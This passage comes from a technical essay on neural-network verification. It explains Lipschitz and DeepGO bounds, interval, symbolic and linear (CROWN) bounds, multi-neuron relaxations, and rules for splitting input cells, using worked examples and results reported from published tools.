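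The search can still succeed with the constant of 4, but it has to divide the input square. Suppose it splits each undecided square into four equal ones. A square of width w has a bound of 1.2 minus the output at its centre minus 2w. All four squares of width 1/2 have negative bounds, though the bound for the one nearest the origin is only 0.05 below zero. Of the 16 squares of width 1/4, nine have positive bounds. The other seven lie along the edges x = 1 and y = 1, where the margin is smallest. Splitting them gives 28 squares of width 1/8, all with positive bounds, the lowest being 0.0125. The proof therefore consists of 37 squares instead of one.

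If the property required the output to stay below 0.9, the same search would return "unsafe". It would find no violation at the centres of the larger squares, where the output is at most 0.875, but it would find an output of 0.9375 at the centre of a square of width 1/8 along one of those two edges.

### DeepGO

A Lipschitz constant can give a tighter bound if the bound uses several points instead of one. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) uses this idea in a tool called DeepGO, which finds the smallest and largest values that a function of a network's outputs takes over a box of inputs, to within a chosen tolerance.

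Suppose only one input varies, between a and b. DeepGO evaluates the margin m at both ends and draws a line downwards from each towards the other, with slope K. If K is at least the true Lipschitz constant, the margin cannot fall below either line. The point where they cross is therefore a lower bound for the whole interval. Its height is

(m(a) + m(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2,

and it lies at (a + b)/2 + (m(a) − m(b))/(2K). DeepGO evaluates the margin at that position, which divides the interval in two, and computes a bound for each part. It then cuts whichever interval has the lowest bound, and it stops when that bound is within the tolerance of the lowest margin found so far. The lines form a sawtooth that rises towards the true curve with each evaluation.

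This is best-first search over cells, where each cell is an interval. It computes the bound from the cell's two endpoints instead of its centre, and splits the cell where the bound is lowest instead of in the middle.

For example, fix y at 0.5 in the max(x, y) network and let x vary from 0 to 1. The margin is 0.7 at x = 0 and 0.2 at x = 1. With K = 2, the two lines cross at x = 0.625, at a height of −0.55. Evaluating the margin there gives 0.575 and splits the interval in two. Both new intervals have a lower bound of 0.0125, so three evaluations are enough to prove that the margin is positive for every x from 0 to 1. With K = 4, the lower bound after three evaluations is still −0.46.

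For several inputs, DeepGO nests these searches. An outer search varies the first input. For each value it tries, an inner search finds the smallest margin over the remaining inputs, and so on down to the last input. If each one-dimensional search took 10 evaluations, two inputs would take 100 and eight would take 100 million. Ruan and colleagues also describe an adaptive version that moves between the unfinished inner searches instead of completing them one by one.

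DeepGO only needs to run the network, so the number of evaluations it needs doesn't depend directly on the number of neurons. It also accepts any layer that has a Lipschitz constant, including the sigmoid and softmax layers that verifiers built only for ReLU networks cannot handle. On a two-input network with 1,000 hidden neurons, DeepGO took 1.8 seconds, while SHERLOCK, a verifier based on integer programming, took almost 8 minutes and Reluplex timed out. Ruan and colleagues copied the results for the other two tools from an earlier paper, which ran them on a more powerful computer.

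They also tested seven image classifiers with up to 19 layers on handwritten digits of 14 by 14 pixels. In each test, 8 pixels could take any value and the other 188 stayed fixed. For one picture of a zero, they reported that the network's confidence in "zero" could not fall below 74.36%, so no change to those 8 pixels could alter its answer. For another network and a picture of a nine, the confidence could fall to 1.8%. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes the method as able to handle large networks but limited by how many inputs vary.

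### When the slope limit is a guess

All of these bounds require K to be large enough. *Derivative-Free Global Optimization Algorithms* (2019) notes that methods of this kind usually need the Lipschitz constant in advance. Because a smaller K makes the search faster, Ruan and colleagues propose estimating it during the search. Their estimate is the steepest slope between neighbouring evaluated points, multiplied by a factor η greater than 1. They argue that this is harmless because the estimate eventually exceeds the true constant as the points fill the interval.

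The evaluated points may never fill the interval. Suppose DeepGO's rule searches the same line, y = 0.5, with η = 2 and a tolerance of 0.05, updating K after each evaluation. It evaluates the margin at x = 0, 1, 0.75, 0.4375 and 0.9375, finds no slope steeper than 1, sets K to 2, and places the smallest margin between 0.169 and 0.2. This is correct for the max(x, y) network, whose smallest margin on the line is 0.2.

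The same search gives the same answer on the altered network from the discussion of testing, which has a narrow spike between x = 0.5 and x = 0.51. None of the five points lies in the spike, so the search misses the margin of −0.305 at x = 0.505. A smaller tolerance would not help, because the search always cuts the interval with the lowest bound. The interval that contains the spike has a bound of 0.26, and there is always an interval next to x = 1 with a bound below 0.2, so the search never cuts the spike's interval again.

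The method is therefore not sound when K is estimated. It is then a systematic test, and a figure such as the 74.36% is proven only if the K used was at least the true constant. Computing K from the weights gives valid bounds, but the max(x, y) example shows how loose they can be even with one hidden layer. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same nested search and still estimates K from observed slopes.

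### Did verification borrow the search from matching?

The two searches are very similar, but I found no evidence in the reference lists that verification borrowed its method from image matching. The three early works on verification discussed here cite older work on optimization and numerical analysis. None of them cites the matching programs of Breuel, Huttenlocher, Mount or Olson, or the window search of Lampert.

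Wang and colleagues credit Ramon Moore's interval analysis and cite his 1962 report on interval arithmetic and his 1979 book. They use a theorem from a later textbook he co-wrote to argue that repeated cutting makes the bounds as tight as desired. To decide which input to cut, they use a measure from Baker Kearfott's work on global search with intervals.

Bunel and colleagues cite Land and Doig for branch and bound and a 2001 article by Hickey, Ju and van Emden for interval arithmetic. An earlier version of their work, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), cites the 2001 article but neither Land and Doig nor any matching papers.

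Ruan and colleagues took the sawtooth from a 1972 paper by Piyavskii and a 1989 book on global optimization by Törn and Žilinskas, and the nesting from more recent work in the same field. Also in 1972, Shubert published a sequential method for finding a function's maximum, and researchers now name the algorithm after both men, as in *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii-Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (2020). *Cumulative Regret Analysis of the Piyavskii--Shubert Algorithm and Its Variants* (2021) describes many later versions. Some replace the sawtooth with a simpler, looser bound, which takes less computation per step but performs worse overall. The centre bound makes a similar trade, since it uses only one point per cell.

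Breuel wrote that the earlier matching programs of Huttenlocher, Mount and their colleagues relied, explicitly or implicitly, on Lipschitz bounds or a related kind of continuity. When he replaced those bounds with interval arithmetic, he called the result "very similar" to the global optimization algorithms that Eldon Hansen published in 1980, and he noted that many of Hansen's convergence results carry over. He also cited the article by Hickey, Ju and van Emden that Bunel and colleagues later used.

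The two fields seem to have separately applied the same older methods, first to poses in the 1990s and then to network inputs in the late 2010s, though a missing citation doesn't prove that nobody had read the earlier work. Breuel did name one addition that matching had made to Hansen's algorithm, a list of the pairs of points that could still match, which each cell passes on to its halves. Networks have a close parallel, because a neuron that is always on or always off throughout a cell stays that way in both halves.

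## Bounding a cell by passing it through the network

The centre bound uses one Lipschitz constant for the whole input space, so it doesn't depend on which neurons are on in a particular cell. Most verifiers instead pass the cell through the network. They start from the range of each input in the cell and compute a range for every neuron, layer by layer, and finally for the margin.

### Interval bounds

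The simplest version keeps two numbers for each neuron, a lower and an upper limit. Suppose the numbers v₁, v₂, … coming out of one layer lie between known limits, and a neuron in the next layer computes w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + b. The largest possible value has every v with a positive weight at its upper limit and every v with a negative weight at its lower limit. The smallest possible value has the opposite. If W⁺ contains the positive weights of the layer, W⁻ contains the negative ones, and l and u are the lists of lower and upper limits, then

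new lower limit = W⁺l + W⁻u + b,

new upper limit = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so the program applies it to both limits, turning [−3, 2] into [0, 2]. It then repeats the two steps for the next layer. For every input in the cell, each neuron's value stays within its limits, so the lower limit on the margin is a valid cell bound.

The first of these steps computes the same bound as Efficient Subwindow Search, in which Lampert and colleagues add the positive weights in the largest window to the negative weights in the smallest. We can treat each patch as an input that is 1 inside the window and 0 outside. Its upper limit is 1 if the largest window contains it, and its lower limit is 1 if the smallest window does. The formula for the new upper limit then gives their bound. A network verifier applies the same rule at every layer, with a ReLU between layers.

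For the max(x, y) network on the whole unit square, the first hidden neuron receives x, which lies in [0, 1]. The second receives y − x, which lies in [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. After the ReLUs, both ranges are [0, 1], so the output lies in [0, 2]. The cell bound on the margin is 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, which is too low to prove that the margin is positive.

No input produces an output of 2, because the first neuron outputs 1 only when x is 1 and the second only when x is 0. As with x − x, interval arithmetic treats the two uses of x as unrelated. This is the dependency problem, and it is worse in networks than in matching because every neuron in the first layer may use every input.

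Wang and colleagues use a toy steering network to show that interval bounds can be too loose. Its inputs are a distance x between 4 and 6 and an angle y between 1 and 5. Its hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output, the steering angle, is the first minus the second. Interval arithmetic gives [11, 27] and [5, 11] for the two neurons and therefore [0, 22] for the output. Both neurons are always active, so the output equals x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16. If the steering angle must not exceed 20, the network is safe, but the interval bound is too loose to prove it. Splitting the range of y in half gives output bounds of [2, 16] and [6, 20], which are tight enough.

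### A proof with 29 interval bounds

Cutting also works for the max(x, y) network. The table shows the earlier quartering search with interval bounds in place of the centre bound.

| Width of the squares | Squares bounded | Proved | Cut | Highest upper limit on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1/4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 1/8 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 1.125 |

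The search computes 29 bounds and ends with 22 proved squares that together cover the region, compared with 37 for the centre bound.

The seven squares that the search had to cut all touch the top edge, y = 1. In any square where the second neuron can be on, the upper limit is the highest x plus the difference between the highest y and the lowest x, which equals the highest y plus the width of the square. The true maximum in a square along the top edge is 1, so the bound is too high by the width and drops below 1.2 only when the width is less than 0.2. Elsewhere the highest y is lower, so wider squares can be proved. For example, the lower right square of width 1/2 contains points where the output is 1, but its highest y is only 0.5, so its upper limit is 1 and the search proves it without cutting it. The centre bound was also too loose along the right edge, because it applies the same constant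 to both inputs. Interval bounds lose accuracy only through x, which the network uses twice.

Some of these cuts seem wasteful. In the upper left square of width 1/2, y is never smaller than x, so the second neuron is always on and the network outputs x + (y − x) = y. The network is linear on that square, yet the square's upper limit is 1.5.

### Keeping formulas instead of numbers

ReluVal avoids this waste by keeping a lower and an upper formula for each neuron, both linear in the network's inputs. Wang and colleagues call the pair a symbolic interval. In the first layer, both formulas are the neuron's weighted sum. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) writes a layer's formulas as two matrices, which start as the first layer's weights with the biases attached as an extra column. Later layers combine the formulas by the same sign rule as before. For an upper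 formula, positive weights multiply the previous layer's upper formulas and negative weights multiply its lower ones.

At each ReLU, the program finds the smallest and largest values that the formulas take in the cell. If the neuron is always on, the formulas pass through unchanged. If it is always off, both become 0. An unstable neuron may be on for some inputs in the cell and off for others, so no single linear formula describes its output. In this case, ReluVal replaces the lower formula with 0 and, if the upper formula can be negative in the cell, replaces it with its largest value there.

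In the steering example, the formulas are 2x + 3y and x + y. Their difference is x + 2y, which gives the exact range [6, 16]. In the upper left square of the max(x, y) network, the x terms cancel and the upper limit is 1. But on the whole unit square the second neuron is unstable, so ReluVal replaces its formula with the range [0, 1]. The output's upper limit is then the largest value of x + 1, which is 2 again.

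With these bounds, the quartering search for the max(x, y) network computes only 13 bounds and ends with 10 squares. The second neuron is unstable on squares whose interior contains part of the diagonal x = y, and the search cuts only those at the upper right corner.

Wang and colleagues found that symbolic intervals removed 85.67% of the overestimation produced by plain intervals. The average number of cuts leading to a cell fell by about half, and the running time fell by 99.99%. The running time can fall much more than the number of cuts because each extra round of cuts can double the number of cells.

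### Linear bounds

ReluVal discards all information about how an unstable neuron depends on the inputs, whereas a linear bound keeps some of that information by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines.

Let z be the number entering the neuron, and suppose that z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of ReLU(z) runs flat from z = l to 0 and then rises to height u at z = u. Because the graph bends upwards, the straight line through its two end points lies on or above it everywhere in between. This line is

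upper line = u(z − l)/(u − l).

For a lower line, we can take αz with any slope α between 0 and 1. This line never rises above the graph, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

The program now works backwards from the margin, replacing each layer's variables with those of the layer before it. In the max(x, y) network on the unit square, h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the two hidden neurons.

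1. The margin is 1.2 − h₁ − h₂.
2. The first neuron is always on, so h₁ = x. The second is unstable, with z = y − x between −1 and 1. Since h₂ has a negative coefficient, a lower bound on the margin needs an upper bound on h₂, and the upper line gives h₂ ≤ (z + 1)/2.
3. The margin is therefore at least 1.2 − x − (y − x + 1)/2, which simplifies to 0.7 − x/2 − y/2.
4. The smallest value of a linear function over a box is at a corner. Each input with a positive coefficient takes its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient takes its upper limit. Here x = y = 1, which gives −0.3.

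The upper line still contains −x/2, which cancels half of x, so the output's upper limit is 1.5 instead of 2. For the lower limit, the program uses the lower line and gets x + α(y − x), which is never below 0 on the square. Hjort and Rezine take α = 1/2 and get the same range, [0, 1.5].

One cell is still not enough to prove the property, but the search now finishes after only two rounds of quartering. After the first round, only the upper right square is undecided, with an upper limit of 1.25. Its four quarters have upper limits of at most 1.125.

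| Kind of bound | Upper limit on the whole square | Bounds computed | Squares in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre bound with constant 4 | 2.5 | 49 | 37 |
| Interval | 2 | 29 | 22 |
| Symbolic interval | 2 | 13 | 10 |
| Linear | 1.5 | 9 | 7 |

In a deeper network, the program repeats steps 2 and 3 for each layer until only the inputs remain. For each neuron, it adds up the effects along every path to the output, then uses the sign of the resulting coefficient to choose between the upper and lower line. An advantage of working backwards is that opposing effects can cancel before the program chooses a line. Suppose that an unstable neuron h feeds two neurons that are always on and copy it, and that the output is the first copy minus the second. When the program works backwards, the coefficients of h cancel and the output is exactly 0. A program that works forwards gives each copy a lower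 and an upper formula, then subtracts the lower formula of one from the upper formula of the other. This leaves a gap because the dependency problem occurs again, with h in place of x.

The method also applies to other functions that can be enclosed between lines. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) uses tangents and chords for smooth S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid. Where the curve bends downwards, any tangent lies above it and the chord between its end points lies below it. The reverse holds where the curve bends upwards. The rule for a product xy in α,β-CROWN follows from the fact that (x − a)(y − c) is never negative if a and c are the lower limits of x and y. Multiplying this out gives xy ≥ cx + ay − ac, which is linear in x and y.

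### Choosing the slope of the lower line

Early verifiers fixed the slope α by a rule. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) presented ReluVal's successor, Neurify, in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*. Neurify gives both lines the slope u/(u − l), which minimizes the largest gap between the lower line and the ReLU. The gap is α|l| at the left end and (1 − α)u at the right end, and the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Both lines are then within u|l|/(u + |l|) of the ReLU. For a neuron whose input ranges from −0.1 to 1, that is about 0.09, whereas ReluVal's constant upper limit can be too high by 1. On average, Neurify's bounds removed 59.64% of the overestimation left by symbolic intervals.

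CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, instead minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2, which is linear in α, so a slope of 0 or 1 always minimizes it. CROWN uses 1 if u is at least |l| and 0 otherwise.

To test this rule, Zhang and colleagues measured how large a box around an image each method could prove safe against one randomly chosen wrong class. They compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, which gives both lines the slope u/(u − l), as Neurify does. On a network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons for small colour photographs, the average half-width of the box was 0.00134 with Fast-Lin and 0.00169 with CROWN, an increase of 26%. On a four-layer network for handwritten digits, the increase was 21%. A method based on a local Lipschitz constant reached only 0.00008 on the first network. Zhang and colleagues say CROWN takes less than twice as long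 as Fast-Lin, but their timings range from 1.7 to 2.3 times as long, depending on the network and the distance measure.

Neither rule depends on the property to be proved. Suppose we need a lower bound on max(x, y) in the cell where x is between 0.4 and 0.5 and y is between 0 and 1. The true minimum is 0.4. The second neuron's input, y − x, lies between −0.5 and 0.6, and the linear lower bound on the output is x + α(y − x), with minimum 0.4(1 − α) over the cell. CROWN's rule sets α = 1, which gives 0. Neurify's rule sets α = 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55, which gives 0.18. The best choice is α = 0, which gives 0.4. Plain intervals also give 0.4, so a linear bound with a badly chosen slope can be looser than an interval bound.

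In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore treat the slopes as adjustable. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can start from CROWN's choice and improve the bound by gradient ascent, moving any slope that leaves the range back inside. In the example, the bound 0.4(1 − α) rises as α falls, so each step lowers α until it reaches 0. If the program stops early, the bound may be loose but is still valid, whereas a bad estimate of a Lipschitz constant during the search can make the bound false. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to these slopes.

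### What tighter bounds cost

Lampert and colleagues described a range of possible bounds when they introduced their window search. The range runs from examining every window in the cell, which gives the exact maximum but saves no work, to returning a large constant, which takes no time but prunes nothing. Bounds for networks involve the same trade-off between tightness and computation.

Interval bounds take the least computation. They need a few multiplications per weight, so bounding a cell takes about as long as running the network a few times. A single backward pass for a linear bound is also fast, and in their tutorial, Li and colleagues compare its running time to that of an ordinary gradient computation. However, drawing the two lines for a neuron requires the limits l and u of its input. The tightest way to get them in this framework is to run a separate backward pass from that neuron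 to the inputs. For a network with m layers of n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues give the total computation as proportional to m²n³. An interval bound takes on the order of mn² steps, so for a network with seven layers of 50 neurons the ratio is roughly 350, ignoring constant factors. Some verifiers save time by using a faster method to get the limits for inner neurons, which makes the lines looser.

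A more computationally demanding option is linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear function subject to linear constraints. For each unstable neuron, the program requires the output to be at least 0, at least z, and at most the upper line. These constraints enclose the ReLU in a triangle, and the solver finds the smallest margin that satisfies the constraints for all the neurons at once. A linear bound with the best possible slopes gives the same answer as the linear program if both use the same limits l and u.

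Xu and colleagues found that optimized slopes can give even tighter bounds than such a linear program. The solver has to keep the inner limits l and u fixed, because treating them as unknowns would make the problem nonlinear. In the backward method, these limits also depend on the slopes of earlier layers, so gradient ascent can tighten them along with the final bound. Tighter inner limits bring the upper lines closer to the ReLUs. The whole computation also runs on a graphics processor, where it takes a tenth to a hundredth as long as a linear program.

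This difference in speed can matter more than the number of subproblems. Xu and colleagues compared their verifier with an older one by Bunel and colleagues that solves linear programs. Both split problems on neurons instead of inputs. On the easiest set of image problems, the older verifier examined 585 subproblems on average and took 522.5 seconds, while the newer one examined 2,589 and took 11.9 seconds. The newer verifier spent about 5 milliseconds on each subproblem, compared with 0.9 seconds for the older one, partly because it processed hundreds of them at once.

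### Bounding several neurons together

All of these methods enclose each unstable neuron separately, using only the range of its input. Even the triangle, the tightest enclosure of this kind, still gives an upper limit of 1.5 for max(x, y) on the unit square. At x = y = 1, the second neuron's input is 0, and the triangle allows any output up to 1/2. Choosing a different α does not help, because the upper line sets this limit.

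A constraint on both hidden neurons at once can give a tighter bound. If the second neuron is on, the sum of the two outputs is x + (y − x) = y, and if it is off, the sum is x. Both x and y are at most 1, so h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, which proves the property without cutting the square. Finding this constraint in such a small network amounts to solving the whole problem by cases. In a large network, a verifier can derive similar constraints for small groups of neurons and add them to the linear program, but the number of possible groups is enormous.

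Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, tested whether a few groups are enough. Their program estimates how much each unstable neuron loosens the output's range, picks the layer with the highest total, and takes the two or three highest-scoring neurons in it. It considers sums in which each chosen neuron has a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1 and at least two coefficients are nonzero. There are 4 such sums for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, so they stopped at three. For each sum, the program computes a limit for every on-off combination of the chosen neurons and keeps the weakest, as in the example above. On a small demonstration network whose output must not be negative, ordinary linear bounds gave the range [−0.15, 40.1]. Adding constraints on two neurons narrowed it to [0.1, 26.1], which proves the property.

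They then ran the verifier Marabou on 344 robustness problems on networks for handwritten digits, with a limit of 235 minutes per problem. They changed only how Marabou computed its first set of bounds.

| Neurons bounded jointly | Problems solved | Average time per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary linear bounds) | 202 | 751 seconds |
| Two or three selected neurons at a time | 301 | 619 seconds |
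| Groups covering nearly all unstable neurons | 94 | 4,622 seconds |

Each version solved a different set of problems, so the counts are a better comparison than the averages. The counts vary a lot between networks. On one with eight layers of 100 neurons, the selective version solved 98 of 100 problems, ordinary linear bounds solved 33, and the version with nearly all neurons solved none. On a smaller network that includes multiplications, the version with nearly all neurons solved all 36 problems, while the selective one solved 29 and ordinary linear bounds solved 10. On a third network, the selective version and ordinary linear bounds solved 18 each.

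Shmuel and Katz used the joint constraints only once per problem, before Marabou began splitting, and returned to ordinary linear bounds for the subproblems because repeating the joint computation would have taken too long. The same restriction applies to a search over input cells, which has to bound every cell it creates.

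## Choosing where to cut a cell

The searches on the max(x, y) network halve each undecided square along both x and y at once. With five inputs, this would split each undecided cell into 32, so verifiers usually halve a cell along one input at a time and need a rule for choosing the input.

A poor rule for choosing which input to cut can make the search much larger. Suppose a network has five inputs, and its bounds become tight enough once the range of one particular input is cut to an eighth of its original width. A search that cuts only that input ends with 8 cells, while one that cuts all five inputs equally ends with 8^5 = 32,768.

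For the steering network, halving the range of y was enough to prove that the angle never exceeds 20. Halving the range of x instead gives output ranges of [1, 20] and [2, 21], so the second half remains undecided and the search has to continue.

### Rules based on widths and slopes

The simplest rule halves the longest edge. If input i runs from lᵢ to uᵢ in the cell, the rule cuts the input with the largest

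uᵢ − lᵢ.

Breuel's matching program used this rule, and α,β-CROWN offers it as an option. It uses no information about the network, and its choices depend on the units of the inputs. In the head-on encounter for ACAS Xu, the distance spans 300 feet and the direction spans 0.12 radians. Unless someone rescales the inputs first, the rule cuts the distance 12 times before it cuts the direction once.

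A second option in α,β-CROWN also takes the slopes of the linear bound into account. If the bound on the margin is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + c, the program cuts the input with the largest

|aᵢ| × (uᵢ − lᵢ).

The linear bound has its minimum at a corner of the cell. When the cell is halved along input i, the half without that corner has a higher minimum, raised by half the product of the input's width and the absolute value of its coefficient. The other half keeps the corner, so its bound improves only if the smaller cell gives a tighter linear bound. A rule that ranks inputs by this product ignores that second effect, which comes from the unstable neurons.

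For example, take the margin 0.3 + 2x + ReLU(y) − y/2, with x between 0 and 1 and y between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 0.3. With CROWN's choice of slope, the linear bound is 0.3 + 2x + y/2, which falls to −0.2 at x = 0 and y = −1. The products of slope and width are 2 for x and 1 for y, so the rule that uses slopes cuts x. But the bound was already exact in x, so it stays at −0.2 in the half with smaller values of x. Cutting y at 0 makes the neuron always on in one half and always off in the other, and both bounds rise to 0.3. The longest-edge rule cuts y, so it happens to make the better choice here. Li and colleagues often prefer the rule that uses slopes but say that it does not always do better.

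ReluVal uses the slopes of the network itself. It works backwards through the layers, counting the slope of each ReLU as 1 if the neuron is on, 0 if it is off, and anything from 0 to 1 if it is unstable. This gives a range for the slope of each output with respect to each input. If Uᵢ is the largest absolute slope in these ranges for input i, ReluVal cuts the input with the largest

Uᵢ × (uᵢ − lᵢ).

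For the steering network, the slopes are 1 for x and 2 for y, and the widths are 2 and 4. The products are 2 and 8, so ReluVal cuts y, which completes the proof.

The same ranges can make some cuts unnecessary. If the slope for an input is never negative, the output is smallest at the lower end of that input's range and largest at the upper end. Wang and colleagues therefore use only the two end points of such an input and never cut it. In the example where the slope rule wrongly cut x, the slope for x is always 2, so ReluVal would set x to 0 and cut y. For max(x, y), both slopes lie between 0 and 1, so the largest output is 1, at x = y = 1. This proves the property without any cuts.

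In *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019) object that Uᵢ may be a loose limit, and that the slope may reach even a tight limit only in a tiny part of the cell. A slope of 200 across a strip 0.0001 wide changes the output by only 0.02, but the rule treats the input as if the slope were 200 across the whole cell.

### Shadow prices

Unstable neurons make the bounds loose, so Rubies-Royo and colleagues choose the cut that should do the most to stabilize those neurons. They find each neuron's limits l and u by linear programming. Along with each limit, the solver returns a shadow price for every constraint, including the sides of the cell. The shadow price is the rate at which the limit would change if that constraint moved slightly.

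In the max(x, y) network, for instance, the input of the second neuron, y − x, has an upper limit of 1 on the unit square, reached at x = 0 and y = 1. Lowering the upper limit on y by 0.1 lowers the neuron's limit by 0.1, so that side has a shadow price of 1. Lowering the upper limit on x doesn't change the neuron's limit, so that side has a shadow price of 0. For later layers, the program computes the rates layer by layer because it also has to account for how the lines around earlier ReLUs move.

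Halving a cell moves one of its sides to the middle. The program multiplies each rate by that distance to estimate the limits l′ and u′ that every neuron would have after the cut. It then chooses the input with the smallest

L(i) = sum of u′ × |l′| over the neurons that would still be unstable.

Each term is twice the area of the triangle that encloses that neuron's ReLU, so L(i) measures the total looseness that would remain. In the example with the margin 0.3 + 2x + ReLU(y) − y/2, cutting x leaves L at 1 and cutting y reduces it to 0, so the rule cuts y.

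The score has weaknesses too. The rates are exact only for small movements, and halving a cell is a large one. The sum also weights every neuron equally, even those that hardly affect the margin.

Rubies-Royo and colleagues compared their rule with the gradient rule on ACAS Xu, using the same linear programs to compute the bounds. On the head-on property, their rule needed 164 cells instead of 464 and took 36% as long. On a property about a distant, much slower intruder, the gain was smaller: their rule needed 4,541 cells instead of 5,241 and took 87% as long. Their rule was faster on eight of the ten properties. On one of the other two, which they tested on a single network, it needed 245 cells instead of 95.

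The shadow prices take almost no extra time to compute, but only because the program already solves linear programs to find the neurons' limits. With 300 neurons and two limits for each, it can have to solve 600 linear programs per cell. A verifier that gets its limits from faster linear bounds would need another way to compute the rates.

### Cutting along a neuron's boundary

All of these rules cut parallel to an axis, but a neuron may switch on or off along a slanted line. In the max(x, y) network, the second neuron switches along the diagonal y = x. Every axis-parallel cell at the upper right corner contains part of that diagonal, however small the cell is. After n cuts of x, the linear upper limit on the output in the rightmost strip of the square is 1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 1). This limit eventually falls low enough to prove that the output stays below 1.2, but it never reaches 1, so it cannot prove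 Hjort and Rezine's stricter requirement that the output never exceed 1.

Their tool, DCut, therefore cuts along the diagonal itself, so that the neuron is on in one part and off in the other. Bounding methods expect a box, and the parts are triangles, so DCut describes them in rotated coordinates:

p = (y − x)/√2 and q = (x + y)/√2.

In the part where y is at least x, p runs from 0 to about 0.71 and q from 0 to about 1.41. The second neuron is on in this part and the first is on throughout the original square, so the output is y, which equals (p + q)/√2. Its upper limit over the new box is (0.71 + 1.41)/1.41, or 1.5, which is no better than before the cut. The box is larger than the triangle it encloses, and its worst corner, at x = 0.5 and y = 1.5, lies outside the original square.

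DCut then returns to the original coordinates but keeps both neurons fixed as on. The output is still y, which is at most 1 in the original square, so the upper limit is now 1. The formula is wrong for points below the diagonal, but they belong to the other part, where the second neuron is off and the output is x. Since x is also at most 1, one cut is enough to complete the proof.

In deeper layers, the input of a neuron is usually not a linear function of the network's inputs, so DCut has only a lower and an upper formula for it. The neuron is certainly on where the lower formula is positive and off where the upper one is negative. It may still be unstable in a strip between these two parts, so a cut can produce three cells. DCut uses a linear programming solver to check that each cell contains at least one point and to find its box in the new coordinates. The linear programs are small because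 they involve only the network's inputs and the cuts made so far.

On ACAS Xu, DCut analysed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.53% of instances, where an instance is one property checked on one network. In one instance, DCut's proof had 17,532 verified subproblems and ReluVal's had 621,592. In another, DCut's had 64 and ReluVal's had 33,000. Some of this reduction may come from DCut's bounds rather than its cuts, because it uses Neurify's linear bounds, which are tighter than ReluVal's symbolic intervals.

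However, DCut was faster in only 11.58% of instances, which Hjort and Rezine attribute to the linear programs. About 91% of instances took DCut less than 10 seconds, and those averaged 0.69 seconds. A large reduction in the number of cells can save little time in a search that short.

### Trimming the part already proved

A cell's linear bound may be negative at the corner where it is lowest but positive in much of the cell. The verifier has then proved the positive part safe, but an ordinary search bounds that part again after the next cut. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the bound to trim the cell.

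Suppose that the margin is at least a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + c throughout the cell. A counterexample can exist only where this expression is zero or less. To find how large xᵢ can be there when aᵢ is positive, the program sets every other input to the value that makes its term smallest. This gives

new upper limit on xᵢ = (−c − sum of the smallest values of the other terms)/aᵢ.

If aᵢ is negative, the same expression gives a new lower limit. The program keeps whichever limit is tighter, the old or the new. The result is the smallest box that contains every input in the cell for which the bound is zero or less.

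For max(x, y) on the unit square, the linear bound on the margin is 0.7 − x/2 − y/2, which is zero or less only where x + y is at least 1.4. Since neither input exceeds 1, both must be at least 0.4, so the square shrinks to width 0.6. A new linear bound on that square shrinks it to width 0.2, and the bound on this smaller square is positive. Trimming proves the property with three linear bounds and no cuts, whereas the quartering search needed nine.

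Cutting a cell before trimming it is usually better. If the program halves the unit square at x = 0.5 and then applies the first bound to each half, the left half shrinks to a square 0.1 wide and the right half to a rectangle 0.5 wide and 0.6 high. Together they cover 31% of the original area, compared with 36% if the program trims the whole square first.

The same inequality can also tighten the limits of the hidden neurons. For each selected neuron, the verifier computes the smallest or largest value of the neuron's linear formula over the part of the cell where the margin's bound is zero or less. With one inequality, this is a linear program that reduces to finding the highest point of a piecewise-linear curve. The verifier finds it by sorting the points where the pieces meet and locating where the slope changes sign. With several inequalities, it adjusts one multiplier at a time, which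 gives valid limits that may not be the tightest.

Zhou and colleagues added these methods to α,β-CROWN and tested them on three benchmarks from the annual verification competition: neural controllers, ACAS Xu, and networks used in computer systems. The table gives the total number of cells and total time for the problems each version verified.

| Version | Controllers | ACAS Xu | Computer systems |
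|---|---|---|---|
| No trimming | 142.3 million cells, 115 s | 7.2 million, 281 s | 4.4 million, 1,581 s |
| Trim, then cut | 92.4 million, 99 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s |
| Cut, then trim | 66.4 million, 98 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s |
| Trim and tighten hidden neurons | 5.3 million, 84 s | 1.5 million, 169 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Tightening the hidden neurons always gave the fewest cells, but was fastest only on the controllers. On the computer-systems benchmark, it took longer than not trimming. Every version verified the same number of problems, except that α,β-CROWN verified 139 ACAS Xu problems with trimming and 138 without. The original version ran out of time on the extra problem, while all the trimming versions finished it within 10 seconds.

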